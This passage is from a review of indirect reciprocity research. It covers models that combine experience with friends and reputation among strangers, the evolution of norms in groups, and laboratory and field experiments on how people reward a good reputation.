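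The leading eight norms did worse, because with 5% misreading and private opinions, ALLC or ALLD could invade every one of them whenever players paid any attention to third parties. In the evolutionary simulations at λ = 0.1 with rare mutations, simple standing and stern judging each survived less than 1% of the time. With more frequent mutations, three of the other norms, including Sugden's standing, could coexist with ALLC and sustain cooperation.

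These simulations used b = 5 and c = 1. This may have put simple standing at a disadvantage, because Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's analysis suggests that its followers have no reason to discriminate once help is worth more than about three times its cost. Springer Nature Communities lists as open questions which norm works best and whether every norm needs a large group of followers to get started.

The model also assumes a well-mixed population, in which every pair is equally likely to meet. A single δ then applies to everyone, and each player uses the same λ for all partners. Most people meet a few others often and many others rarely, so they might rely on experience with friends and on reputation with strangers. The proof that mixing experience and reputation creates no new cooperative equilibria does not cover players who vary λ by partner, which later models with local and global interactions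 allow.

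## Friends known by experience, strangers known by reputation, 2024 to 2026

When groups are reshuffled, some partners usually stay together. In *A model of local and global reciprocity*, Kawakatsu, Murase and colleagues (2026) study a modeled population in which everyone has a few lasting partners and many passing ones. Image scoring fails among strangers because unconditional cooperators (ALLC) do better than discriminators, and they ask whether a few lasting ties can make it work.

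### Local and global games

A very large population is divided into small, fixed neighbourhoods of n players. In each round, a player meets either a random neighbour (a local game) or a random stranger (a global game), and each can help the other.

- In local games, players use tit-for-tat. They help a neighbour whose last local act was to help.
- In global games, they are discriminators and go by public reputation.
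- Image scoring applies to both kinds of game, so refusing a friend also damages a player's reputation among strangers.

Observers misjudge an act with probability α. Intended help fails with probability ε (which stood for misreading in the previous section), but nobody helps by accident. Players copy only their neighbours, so a newcomer spreads if it earns more than the neighbours it plays with.

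The table gives average payoffs per round when an ALLC or an ALLD player enters a neighbourhood of two, with b = 3, c = 1 and both errors at 10%.

| Share of local games | ALLC player | Its neighbour | ALLD player | Its neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.36 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| 50% | 1.42 | 1.52 | 0.135 | 0.141 |
| 80% | 1.49 | 1.83 | 0.054 | 0.042 |

ALLC spreads in the first row and ALLD in the last. In the middle row, the neighbours do better than either newcomer.

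### Why the two ranges overlap

Two tit-for-tat neighbours eventually stop helping each other for good, because a single accidental refusal can end their cooperation and nobody ever helps by accident. A neighbour who always tries to cooperate (ALLC) keeps restarting it. The ALLC player helps its neighbour 90% of the time and gets help 81% of the time, so the neighbour earns 1.89 per local game and the ALLC player 1.53. Helping the ALLC player also gives the neighbour a good reputation among strangers. Most strangers have bad reputations, so the neighbour rarely has to help them in return. These advantages grow as the share of local games increases.

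An ALLD player and its neighbour both earn nothing from each other. The neighbour can do better only among strangers, by helping those in good repute and getting help later. Helping a stranger costs c and raises the chance of a good reputation by 1 − 2α. This reputation lasts until the player's next act, and it is useful only if the next game is global. If L is the share of local games, helping therefore pays when

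(1 − L)(1 − 2α)(1 − ε)b > c.

In the example, L must be below 54%. Above that level, refusals in local games overwrite a good reputation too often for it to be worth earning.

ALLC players lose to their neighbours in local games, while ALLD players break even. ALLC players therefore need more global games to spread than discriminators need to keep ALLD out, and this leaves a range in between. For neighbourhoods of two, Kawakatsu and colleagues prove that such a range exists if and only if

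b/c > 1/[(1 − 2α)(1 − ε)].

With both errors at 10%, help must be worth more than 1.39 times its cost. Discriminators need the same ratio to keep ALLD out when all games are global, so excluding ALLC as well doesn't require a larger benefit. It does require the right mixture of games, and at low benefits the range is very narrow:

| Benefit-to-cost ratio | Share of local games that keeps out both |
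|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.1% to 7.4% |
| 3 | 42% to 54% |
| 5 | 55% to 72% |

### Larger neighbourhoods

The size of the neighbourhood makes no difference to ALLD, because cooperation with its neighbours ends anyway. But a larger neighbourhood makes ALLC harder to keep out. In a neighbourhood of three, the two tit-for-tat players also meet each other and copy each other's accidental refusals, so they help in 74% of their local games instead of 81%, which lowers their reputations.

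With b = 3 and an error rate of 10%, three neighbours keep out unconditional cooperators (ALLC) only if more than 59% of games are local, and unconditional defectors (ALLD) only if fewer than 54% are, so no mixture of local and non-local games keeps out both. Three neighbours can keep out both if errors are much more common, for example if 40% of intended help fails, but four neighbours cannot even then.

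In neighbourhoods of more than two, tit-for-tat players respond to a neighbour's last local act even if it was directed at someone else, so local play already includes some indirect reciprocity. Kawakatsu and colleagues suspect that ALLC would be even harder to exclude if players responded only to how a neighbour had treated them.

### Stability with little cooperation

Kawakatsu and colleagues conclude that combining the two kinds of reciprocity stabilizes cooperation under image scoring. The strategy they test does resist both newcomers, but, like strict discriminators in groups of three, it does so in a population that has mostly stopped cooperating. When half of the games are local, its followers never help their neighbours in the long run and help strangers 14% of the time, or 7% overall. If all games were global, they would help 32% of the time.

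The result also depends on whom players copy. In the middle row of the first table, the ALLC player earns less than its neighbour but about ten times as much as the rest of the population, which averages 0.14. If players sometimes copied successful strangers, ALLC would spread.

The result doesn't contradict the proof that mixing experience and reputation adds no cooperative equilibrium in a well-mixed population. That proof concerns Nash equilibria, and the strategy is not one, because a player could gain by switching to ALLC. The strategy survives only because the switch would benefit the player's neighbour even more.

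ALLC and ALLD are also rather crude rivals, since both treat friends and strangers alike. A subtler newcomer could play tit-for-tat with its neighbour but help every stranger. In the example with half the games local, this player would earn 0.17 and its neighbour 0.14, so it could spread. It does better than its neighbour whenever L is below 54%, the range in which discriminators keep ALLD out. Image scoring's old weakness therefore returns once a strategy can treat friends and strangers differently.

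Kawakatsu and colleagues find that the range disappears if accidental help is as likely as accidental refusal. Its two limits then coincide for every combination of parameters, so either ALLC or ALLD can always spread.

### A friend with a bad name

Tit-for-tat players ignore what strangers think of their friends. Kawakatsu and colleagues also consider players who take both kinds of information into account. These players always help a neighbour who helped last time and has a good reputation, and never help one who did neither. Two probabilities cover the conflicts:

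- p is the probability of helping a neighbour who helped last time but has a bad reputation
- q is the probability of helping a neighbour who refused last time but has a good reputation.

p measures forgiveness of a bad reputation, and q measures forgiveness of bad conduct within the neighbourhood. The next table shows how often players help when everyone follows the same rule and half of the games are local.

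| When players help a neighbour | p | q | Help with errors of 1.25% | Help with errors of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct and reputation are both good | 0 | 0 | 1% | 7% |
| Conduct is good (tit-for-tat) | 1 | 0 | 1% | 7% |
| Reputation is good | 0 | 1 | 33% | 32% |
| Either is good | 1 | 1 | 95% | 65% |

Both kinds of forgiveness increase cooperation, and the most forgiving rule increases it most. If players can forgive only so much in total, forgiving bad conduct usually helps more than forgiving a bad name, because only forgiving bad conduct can restart cooperation between neighbours who have both stopped helping. A player who has refused a friend can regain a good reputation by helping strangers, and the friend then helps again. Forgiving a bad name applies only to friends who are still helping.

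The order can reverse when errors are rare and players already forgive a lot. At an error rate of 1.25%, players who forgive every bad reputation and half of all bad conduct help 92% of the time, compared with 86% for players who forgive all bad conduct and half of all bad reputations.

### When leniency lets defectors in

An ALLD player benefits from a forgiving neighbour only when observers mistake its refusals for help. The neighbour helps the defector in about 1% of their games if each error rate is 1.25%, and in 16% if each is 20%. Kawakatsu and colleagues find that for pairs, the most forgiving rule can keep out both ALLC and ALLD at the lower error rate but not at the higher one. It narrowly fails at 10%, because the share of local games must be below 40% to keep ALLD out and above 42% to keep ALLC out.

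With a third neighbour, cooperation and stability no longer conflict. Two forgiving players still occasionally help the defector, but they also help each other, so the most forgiving rule resists both newcomers even at an error rate of 20%. Larger neighbourhoods therefore weaken tit-for-tat but can strengthen forgiving players.

The earlier objections are also somewhat weaker where the forgiving rule works. With an error rate of 1.25% and 60% of games played locally, players help about 95% of the time. An ALLC player would earn 1.93, only slightly more than the population average of 1.90, so strangers would have little reason to copy it.

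It matters that the rule still refuses neighbours with two marks against them. Generous tit-for-tat players forgive some refusals whatever the neighbour's reputation, so they also forgive defectors known to be bad. In the model, more of this indiscriminate generosity tends to shrink the range in which players keep out both ALLC and ALLD.

*Reputation or personal experience?* describes simulations of the same basic idea, which Yamamoto, Okada and Suzuki published in 2025 as "tolerant integrated reciprocity". Their players refuse to cooperate only if a partner has both defected on them and earned a bad reputation. This rule maintained cooperation under more norms than reputation alone did, especially when errors were common, and was particularly robust when combined with the standing norm. Their population had no neighbourhoods, so the advantage of requiring two bad signals does not seem to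 depend on players interacting locally.

### Does private conduct become public?

Kawakatsu and colleagues assume that everyone agrees about reputations. Image scoring depends less on this agreement than the leading eight strategies do, but without a shared source of reputations, each player would have to remember the conduct of many strangers, which the model is meant to make unnecessary.

They also assume that strangers learn how people treat their friends. If local conduct were completely private, refusing a friend would no longer damage a player's reputation. In the first example, tit-for-tat players in neighbourhoods of two would then keep out both ALLC and ALLD whenever more than 65% of games were local. The basic result therefore holds without this assumption, although players would still cooperate very little.

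In *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions*, Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak study a population in which public acts always affect reputation and private acts only occasionally do. Honest players, who cooperate in both situations, compete with hypocrites, who cooperate only in public. The reason to cooperate in private is the risk of being found out, rather than the risk that the other player will retaliate.

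In *Coevolution of social norms and cooperation in public and private situations* (2023), the norms themselves evolve. Once the risk that others observe private conduct exceeds a threshold, the norms that emerge reward people for behaving consistently in public and private or penalize them for inconsistency. These norms promote cooperation in both settings. Image scoring cannot do this because it judges each act separately.

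### Asking friends instead of reading a public record

People who have no public record to consult can ask others what they think of a stranger. In *Cooperation and social organization depend on weighing private and public reputations*, Cavaliere, Yang and colleagues (2024) simulate 100 players who meet in random pairs. Each player keeps a score for everyone they have played, raising it when that person cooperates and lowering it when that person defects. A player's friends are the people with a positive score, so friendships develop from experience instead of being fixed in advance.

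Before each game, players compare their own score for the partner with the opinions of others. Friend-focused players ask only their friends. Heider players, named after the psychologist Fritz Heider, also ask their enemies and believe the opposite of what they hear, so an enemy's enemy counts as a friend. Defectors ask nobody. When experience and advice conflict, p and q apply as above, with advice in place of public reputation.

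| Priority | p | q | Outcome with all three types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 0.2 | 0.8 | Cycles of cooperation, polarization and defection |
| Own experience | 0.8 | 0.2 | Few defectors, but little cooperation |
| Either is enough | 0.8 | 0.8 | Stable cooperation, mostly among friend-focused players |

The cycles begin when Heider players replace friend-focused ones. The population splits into hostile camps, and defectors then take over. Defectors defect on each other and so dislike each other. After one defector exploits a Heider player, that player therefore tends to regard the other defectors as friends. Friend-focused players don't make this mistake, and they rebuild cooperation after the collapse.

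Relying on friends also avoids the main problem with image scoring, which is that a justified refusal to help damages a player's reputation. If A refuses to help a defector, only the defector thinks worse of A, and friend-focused players don't ask defectors for their opinion. A's reputation therefore suffers little, even though nobody applies a norm like standing or knows why A refused.

Cavaliere and colleagues find that friend-focused players dominate when p is above about 0.4 and q is above about 0.5. This supports the case for forgiveness in a very different model. But p and q are fixed in each simulation, so the results show which populations do well, not whether players would evolve to be this forgiving. Nobody in the simulations spreads false information, so trusting friends' advice may be safer there than in real life.

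### Groups that exchange strategies but not players

In *Computational evolution of social norms in well-mixed and group-structured populations*, Murase and Hilbe (2024) study players who never meet anyone from another group but occasionally copy the strategy of someone in one. This is almost the reverse of the neighbourhood model, in which people play with strangers but copy only their neighbours.

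Each strategy combines a norm with a rule for when to help. There are 4,096 third-order combinations, or 2,080 if those that differ only in swapping the labels "good" and "bad" are counted as one. Murase and Hilbe let all 2,080 compete, with opinions kept private and new strategies appearing rarely. The calculation took about 550 million simulations of a million donation games each.

| Available strategies | One well-mixed population of 50 | Many separate groups of 50 |
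|---|---|---|
| 36 second-order strategies | Almost no cooperation | Mostly below 50% |
| 2,080 third-order strategies | Below 20% | Almost full cooperation for a wide range of parameters |

In the well-mixed population, some of the leading eight can replace defectors. ALLC players then replace these strategies by chance, directly or through other cooperative strategies, and defectors return. Simple standing is also barely able to spread among defectors, because they regain good reputations by refusing to help each other. It resists defectors once it is common, so a test against rare newcomers doesn't reveal this weakness. The same caution applies to the neighbourhood model.

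When there are many groups, some always consist of defectors. Players in other groups keep imitating them, so groups of unconditional cooperators (ALLC) don't last long enough for ALLC to take over the whole population. Members of cooperative groups earn more, so outsiders copy them more often. Sugden's standing is the most successful norm, partly because it approves of all help, which limits disagreement.

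Players in these groups never have to deal with strangers, so the groups do not show how cooperation survives regrouping. Murase and Hilbe contrast their model with a 2023 model by Taylor Kessinger and colleagues, in which people play across group boundaries and members of each group share opinions through gossip. Stern judging does best in that model but fails in Murase and Hilbe's. The best norm may therefore depend less on whether a population has groups than on whether group members agree about other people.

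The well-mixed population's size may also partly explain its low level of cooperation. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak (2026) finds that direct reciprocity often fails to establish cooperation among 100 players when new strategies are very rare. Among 1,000 players who try new strategies 1% of the time, it establishes cooperation in all the prisoner's dilemmas he studied. A large population can hold many strategies at once, and this variety slows the drift towards ALLC, much as variety between groups does in Murase and Hilbe's simulations.

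Indirect reciprocity may not benefit in the same way, since frequent new strategies weakened it in the 2021 simulations with 50 players. Simulating reputations among 1,000 players would also take far more computation, because when each player has a private opinion of every other, there are about a million opinions to track.

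## Experiments in which people change partners, 2000 to 2026

Laboratory groups are much smaller than the populations in most models, so random partners soon meet again. Experimenters who want to study indirect reciprocity alone must therefore prevent repeated meetings or hide participants' identities. Most have used the donation game in pairs and paid participants according to their decisions.

### Help for strangers with a record

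In 2000, Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski tested whether people follow something like image scoring. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (Milinski, 2016) describes the design. Eighty Swiss students in eight groups of ten played six rounds under pseudonyms, each acting once as donor and once as recipient per round. A gift cost the donor 2 francs and was worth 4 to the recipient. Donors saw all of the recipient's earlier decisions and knew direct reciprocity was impossible.

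In seven of the eight groups, recipients who got money had a higher average image score than those who got nothing. If scores had made no difference, at least seven groups would show this pattern about 3.5% of the time. Students who rarely gave helped only people with very high scores. Every group could see the records, so the experiment doesn't show whether the records made people help more.

Gary Bolton, Elena Katok and Axel Ockenfels (2005) had 192 participants play 14 rounds and varied how much history donors could see. In one condition, donors saw nothing about the recipient. In a second, they saw what the recipient had done as a donor, and in a third, they also saw how the recipient's own partner had behaved before that. Tateishi and Imada (2026), in *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, report that people cooperated most when they could see the most history.

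People also gave much less often when giving cost more. Gaudeul and colleagues reanalyzed the original data for the condition with the most information and found that people gave 86% of the time when a gift cost a fifth of its benefit, and 46% of the time when it cost three fifths.

Gaudeul and colleagues also ran a similar experiment with 168 people in groups of 12. It lasted 11 periods, so everyone could meet each of the 11 others once. A gift was worth 25 units to the recipient and cost the giver 5 units in half the groups and 10 in the other half. The table shows how often people gave, depending on what their partner had done in the previous period. The last two rows pool the periods in which people also knew how their partner's previous partner had behaved.

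| Partner's last decision | Gift costs 5 | Gift costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown (first period) | 74% | 67% |
| Gave | 86% | 79% |
| Refused | 48% | 43% |

On these averages, a gift raised the chance of getting help from the next partner by about 37 percentage points, worth about 9 units. That is clearly more than the lower cost of 5, but slightly less than the higher cost of 10. This comparison has the same form as image scoring's condition q > c/b, with the 37 points in place of q. People still gave 68% of the time at the higher cost, so they may have had reasons to give besides the expected return.

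Overall, people gave barely more often than in the first period, when they knew nothing about their partners. Records therefore mainly directed help towards people who had given. The records may also have prevented a decline in giving, since contributions to anonymous public goods usually fall from round to round.

### From one game to another

People can also carry a reputation from one kind of game to another. In 2002, Milinski, Dirk Semmann and Hans-Jürgen Krambeck had groups of six alternate between a public goods game and a donation game for 16 rounds, using the same pseudonyms in both. People who had not contributed to the public good received less help in the next donation round, and contributions stayed at their high initial level.

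The last four rounds were all public goods games. The experimenters announced this to some groups but not to others. Contributions collapsed in the groups that knew no more donation rounds would follow, which suggests that people had been contributing to protect their reputations.

Semmann and colleagues then gave each player two names, one used in both games and one used only in the public goods game. Ten groups of six played ten public goods rounds under the name that carried over, then five under the other name. Ten more groups used the names in the opposite order. Milinski reports that people cooperated much more under the name that carried over, whichever name they used first.

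These experiments show that people try to build a good reputation when it will carry over to another game. They don't show what happens when groups are reshuffled, because the same six people played both games. Everyone in the group also benefited from each contribution, so a donor who rewarded a contributor was partly returning a favour.

Milinski also notes that people gain a good reputation by rewarding others but not by punishing them, even when the punishment is justified. Punishers therefore probably can't count on goodwill to cover the cost of punishing. Milinski's point is consistent with dos Santos and Wedekind's model of punishment reputations, where a known punisher gets others to contribute through the threat of a fine and doesn't need to be liked.

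### Larger groups

The models of reshuffled groups predict that reputation works less well as groups grow. Wu, Balliet and colleagues (2020), in *Cooperation in Groups of Different Sizes*, tested 1,132 people online in groups of 4, 20 or 40. Each person decided once whether to put 20 tokens into a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group, so contributors got back 40% of their contribution in a group of 4 and 4% in a group of 40.

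In one condition, decisions were anonymous. In another, other members could see them and then choose a partner for a second game, where they could give that partner 6 tokens, which would triple in value. The odds of contributing were 2.28 times as high when decisions were visible in this way as when they were anonymous (95% confidence interval 1.63 to 3.18). This would raise a contribution rate from 65% to 81%.

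The researchers found no evidence that the effect depended on group size. This does not necessarily contradict Suzuki and Akiyama's results for strict discriminators, because the conditions were very different. People played the public goods game only once, so refusals had no time to spread. They could also reward one cooperative person directly, whereas strict discriminators have to help the whole group or nobody. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference from earlier simulations to competition for partners, which gives people in large groups a strong reason to look cooperative.

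### Insiders and outsiders

Milinski concludes that a good reputation attracts help even from members of another group, if they know about it. Other researchers think people expect reputations to matter mainly within their own group. According to this theory, called group-bounded indirect reciprocity, people assume that everyone in their group takes part in the same system of reputations, so they expect more help from insiders and care more about what insiders think of them.

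There is good evidence that people expect more help from insiders, but the evidence that they care more about insiders' opinions is mixed. Tateishi and Imada cite an experiment by Mifune and colleagues (2010) in which a picture of watching eyes made people more generous to insiders but not to outsiders. But Romano, Balliet and Wu (2017) found that concern for reputation increased cooperation with both groups.

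Tateishi and Imada asked whether people also judge insiders and outsiders differently. They divided 604 Japanese participants into two groups by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Everyone then read 16 scenarios from a donation game and rated each donor from 0 (bad) to 100 (good). The scenarios varied the donor's group, the recipient's group, the donor's decision and the recipient's record. Recipients had given in either all or none of their last five turns as a donor.

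Participants rated donors about 4 points higher when both donor and recipient were insiders than when both were outsiders. They also paid more attention to an insider's reasons for giving. Donors who gave got a better rating if the recipient had a good record, and this gap was 6 points larger among insiders (95% credible interval 3.3 to 8.8). When donors refused, the researchers found no difference between insiders and outsiders in how much the recipient's record affected the rating.

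People therefore seem to apply much the same norm to both groups, with a small bonus for insiders. Nakamura and Masuda's model shows that favouritism can arise without such a bonus if each group forms its own opinions. However, the experiment's participants judged imaginary donors, and nobody in the scenarios changed groups, so the experiment shows how people judge outsiders but not whether a reputation earned in one group brings help in another. Tateishi and Imada add that real groups have histories and stereotypes, which may influence judgements more than a preference for Klee's paintings does.

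### When experience and reputation compete

de Melo, Terada and Santos (2021), in *Emotion expressions shape human social norms and reputations*, gave people a reputation to start with and then plenty of experience. Each of 711 participants played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with one counterpart, which was in fact a computer program. The instructions described the counterpart's reputation as negative, unknown or positive, supposedly on the basis of questionnaires. The program then played either generously, forgiving most defections, or extortionately, cooperating just enough to keep the participant cooperating. Its virtual face also showed cooperative emotions, competitive ones or none.

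In the first round, only the stated reputation affected whether people cooperated. The next table shows what affected cooperation over all 20 rounds. F is the ratio of the variation between conditions to the variation within them. Partial η² is the share of the variation that a factor explains once the effects of the other factors are removed.

| Factor | F | Partial η² |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reputation | 5.65 | 1.6% |
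| Counterpart's conduct | 155.51 | 18.3% |
| Counterpart's emotions | 5.35 | 1.5% |

By the second measure, conduct mattered about 11 times as much as reputation, but reputation still had a detectable effect. People cooperated less with counterparts who had a bad reputation. They treated those with an unknown reputation much like those with a good one, as Nowak and Sigmund's discriminators do.

The stated reputation had a stronger effect on people's opinions of the counterpart after the game, explaining 6.7% of the variation in them. First impressions may therefore last longer in people's opinions than in their actions. A generous counterpart that started with a bad reputation ended up with a good one only if it also showed cooperative emotions.

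The design favoured experience, because 20 rounds give much more information than one label, and the label was not based on anything participants had seen the counterpart do. The result fits Schmid and colleagues' simulations, in which direct reciprocity prevails when the same pairs meet very often. It doesn't show how people would weigh a well-documented reputation against one or two meetings.

Shiraki and Igarashi (2017), in *We Can't Return Evil for Good*, studied cases where reputation and direct reciprocity conflict. In three scenario experiments, they asked Japanese students and crowdsourcing workers in Japan and worldwide whether they would help a colleague. When the relationship was reciprocal, people tended to agree even if the colleague had a bad reputation. When it was not reciprocal, they were less willing to help if the colleague's reputation was bad than if it was good.

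In Kawakatsu and colleagues' model, forgiving a friend's bad reputation in this way usually increases cooperation. But in the scenarios, people only said what they would do, and a real favour might be a greater burden than they imagined.

The weight people give to their own experience of a partner may also depend on the partner's reputation, and the reverse. Molleman's *Personal experience and reputation interact in human decisions to help reciprocally* reports an experiment with baseline, noise and asymmetric treatments. The 2021 model has no such interaction, because each new observation replaces the old opinion if the player takes note of it.

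### Do people excuse justified refusals?

In 2001, Milinski and colleagues tested whether people excuse justified refusals, as the leading-eight norms require. In each of 23 groups, six ordinary players played 16 rounds with a seventh whom they had secretly instructed never to help. Refusing to help this player should damage a donor's reputation under image scoring but not under the standing rule.

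Other players refused to help these donors almost as often as image scoring predicts, and much more often than standing predicts. The donors also gave more often to everyone else, as if to make up for their own refusal. They would have had no reason to do this if they had expected the others to excuse it.

Later studies had different results. Tateishi and Imada review seven studies, including one by Milinski and colleagues and one by Bolton and colleagues. Three others are paid experiments by Ule and colleagues (2009), Swakman, Molleman and colleagues (2016), and Okada, Yamamoto and colleagues (*Experimental evidence of selective inattention in reputation-based cooperation*, 2018). The remaining two, by Mashima and Takahashi (2008) and Yamamoto and colleagues (2020), asked people to judge scenarios. The table also includes one experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues and one by Tateishi and Imada.

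| Study | People | Method | How people treated someone who had refused a bad partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milinski and colleagues | 161 | Paid game | Refused them almost as often as image scoring predicts |
| Bolton and colleagues | 192 | Paid game | Helped them more than after an unjustified refusal |
| Ule and colleagues | 140 | Paid game | 17–25% followed standing, 40–50% image scoring |
| Swakman and colleagues | 160 | Paid game | Helped them more than after an unjustified refusal |
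| Okada and colleagues | 152 | Paid game, computer partners | Helped them more than after an unjustified refusal |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | 168 | Paid game | Hardly any difference on average |
| Mashima and Takahashi | 282 | Scenarios | Rated them more positively |
| Yamamoto and colleagues | 200 | Scenarios | Rated them as neutral |
| Tateishi and Imada | 604 | Scenarios | Rated them 16 points higher, but were less willing to give to them |

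The support from Bolton and colleagues is weaker than it looks. In Gaudeul and colleagues' recalculation, donors at the low cost helped 71% of the time after a justified refusal and 50% after an unjustified one, but few donors met someone who had refused, so these rates come from only seven and ten decisions respectively. At the high cost, more than half of the decisions concerned someone who had refused, but the rates were close, at 31% and 26%.

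In their own experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues avoided such small numbers by asking everyone in two of the periods what they would do in each possible case. In the last period, the most common strategies were these:

- 29% always gave.
- 27% gave only to people who had given, as under image scoring.
- 11% never gave.
- 11% refused only people who had refused someone uncooperative.
- 10% refused only people who had refused someone cooperative, as under standing.

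The last two groups are almost the same size and behave in opposite ways, so their effects cancel out in the averages. People may therefore use information about a partner's reasons more often than average helping rates suggest, but only about one in ten used it the way the standing rule requires.

In Gaudeul and colleagues' evolutionary model, all of these strategies except never giving can coexist stably at both costs. Even the strange rule of refusing only those who refused someone uncooperative helps to punish habitual defectors in the model, because they are more likely than others to have such a record. The participants who never gave do not fit the model, and there were too many of them to explain as mistakes.

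### The price of knowing why

Information about reasons takes effort to obtain and use. In Swakman and colleagues' experiment, people played 100 rounds in groups of ten. Helping cost 200 points and gave the recipient 250. About 30% of participants took a partner's reasons into account when they could look them up for free, but only about 10% did when they had to pay. Roughly 40% relied only on whether the partner had helped in both cases. People who asked for reasons were most interested in why someone had refused.

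In each of more than 50 rounds of an experiment by Okada and colleagues, a student could give up 100 points so that a recipient received 300. Before deciding, the student could uncover up to four pieces of information about what the recipient had done in earlier rounds or about the records of the people the recipient had dealt with. The other players were computer programs, although the students believed they were people.

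If students first saw that the recipient had helped, the record of the person helped made no difference. If they saw that the recipient had refused, they were less likely to help when the person refused had a good record. The estimated coefficient is −0.287. If it refers to one more act of help in that person's last five rounds, each such act reduced the odds of helping the refuser by about a quarter. (A flowchart in the paper describes the opposite pattern, but it conflicts with both the estimate and the text.)

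Some students looked first at the record of the recipient's earlier partner. If that record was good, they responded strongly to whether the recipient had helped. If it was bad, the recipient's action had no significant effect, even though students usually looked it up. Okada and colleagues call this selective inattention. It resembles a norm called staying, under which people keep their existing opinion of anyone who deals with a bad partner, so a donor who refuses to help a bad partner neither loses nor gains standing.

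The evidence for selective inattention comes from 254 decisions. The estimated effect was 0.27 for bad records and 1.40 for good ones, so the students probably paid less attention to conduct towards bad partners. They may not have ignored it completely, because an effect that is not significant may still exist.

### Why judgements and actions differ

Milinski suggests that people rely on image scoring because standing stops working when information is missing. To know whether a refusal was justified, an observer must know the reputation of the person refused, which may depend on another refusal, and so on. Missing a few decisions matters less with a running score, since someone with a score of +15 would still have a good reputation.

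Tateishi and Imada offer a related explanation for why their results differ from Milinski's. Their participants only had to judge a scenario, whereas players in a game must also remember past rounds and make their own decisions. No experiment in their review varied this mental load directly.

It cannot explain everything, however, because Tateishi and Imada's own participants were inconsistent. They rated a donor who refused a good recipient lower than one who refused a bad recipient, but the odds that they would give money to the first donor were about three times as high. This is the reverse of what standing requires. Tateishi and Imada wonder whether Japanese participants dislike people who seem excessively generous, but they have no firm explanation. The gifts were hypothetical, so the test is worth repeating with real money.

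### A field experiment

*Indirect Reciprocity; A Field Experiment* (van Apeldoorn and Schram, 2016) is the only field experiment considered here. It took place in an online community of 5.5 million members who provide one another with a free service when they travel. The participants did not know they were in an experiment. The researchers created profiles of travellers and used them to send 189 requests to members around the world. In some profiles, earlier guests confirmed that the traveller had provided the service to others. In the rest, friends described the traveller as a good person but mentioned no such help.

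| Traveller | Requests | Accepted at once, with a history of helping | Accepted at once, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch women | 60 | 27% | 3% |
| Dutch men | 53 | 25% | 12% |
| Israeli women | 38 | 21% | 26% |
| Israeli men | 38 | 42% | 16% |
| All | 189 | 28.1% | 12.9% |

A history of helping strangers more than doubled the acceptance rate, raising it by 15 percentage points (simple 95% confidence interval about 4 to 26 points). The website's administrators removed the profiles after a few days, which probably lowered the number of replies but affected both kinds of profile about equally.

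The researchers also checked whether people pass help on after receiving it, but members who had often used the service were no more likely to accept a request. Brandt and Sigmund's model likewise gives no advantage to passing help on.

### Doubts about real life

Bshary and Raihani (2017), in *Helping in humans and other animals*, argue that there is still little evidence of indirect reciprocity outside the laboratory. They object that one prominent field study shows only that people care about their reputation. Demonstrating indirect reciprocity also requires showing that others voluntarily reward people with good reputations.

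They also question what laboratory experiments measure. Participants may do what they think the experimenter expects, and a player who admires someone's generosity can often express this only by giving them money. In everyday life, the player might thank that person, praise them to others or try to befriend them.

People's wish to find a good partner could explain much of what looks like indirect reciprocity. Bshary and Raihani point out that a single productive relationship can be valuable enough to make up for several small favours that don't lead to one. People might therefore reward generous strangers because, outside the laboratory, doing so sometimes starts a lasting exchange. They may keep this habit in experiments where they will never meet the stranger again.

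The travel experiment avoids two of these problems, since members did not know that researchers were watching and did reward those who had helped others. But it can't rule out that members were looking for a good partner. A traveller who has provided the service to others might later provide it to the member who accepts the request, and members may also trust such a traveller more. Researchers could test the first possibility by checking whether members who never travel favour helpful travellers just as much.
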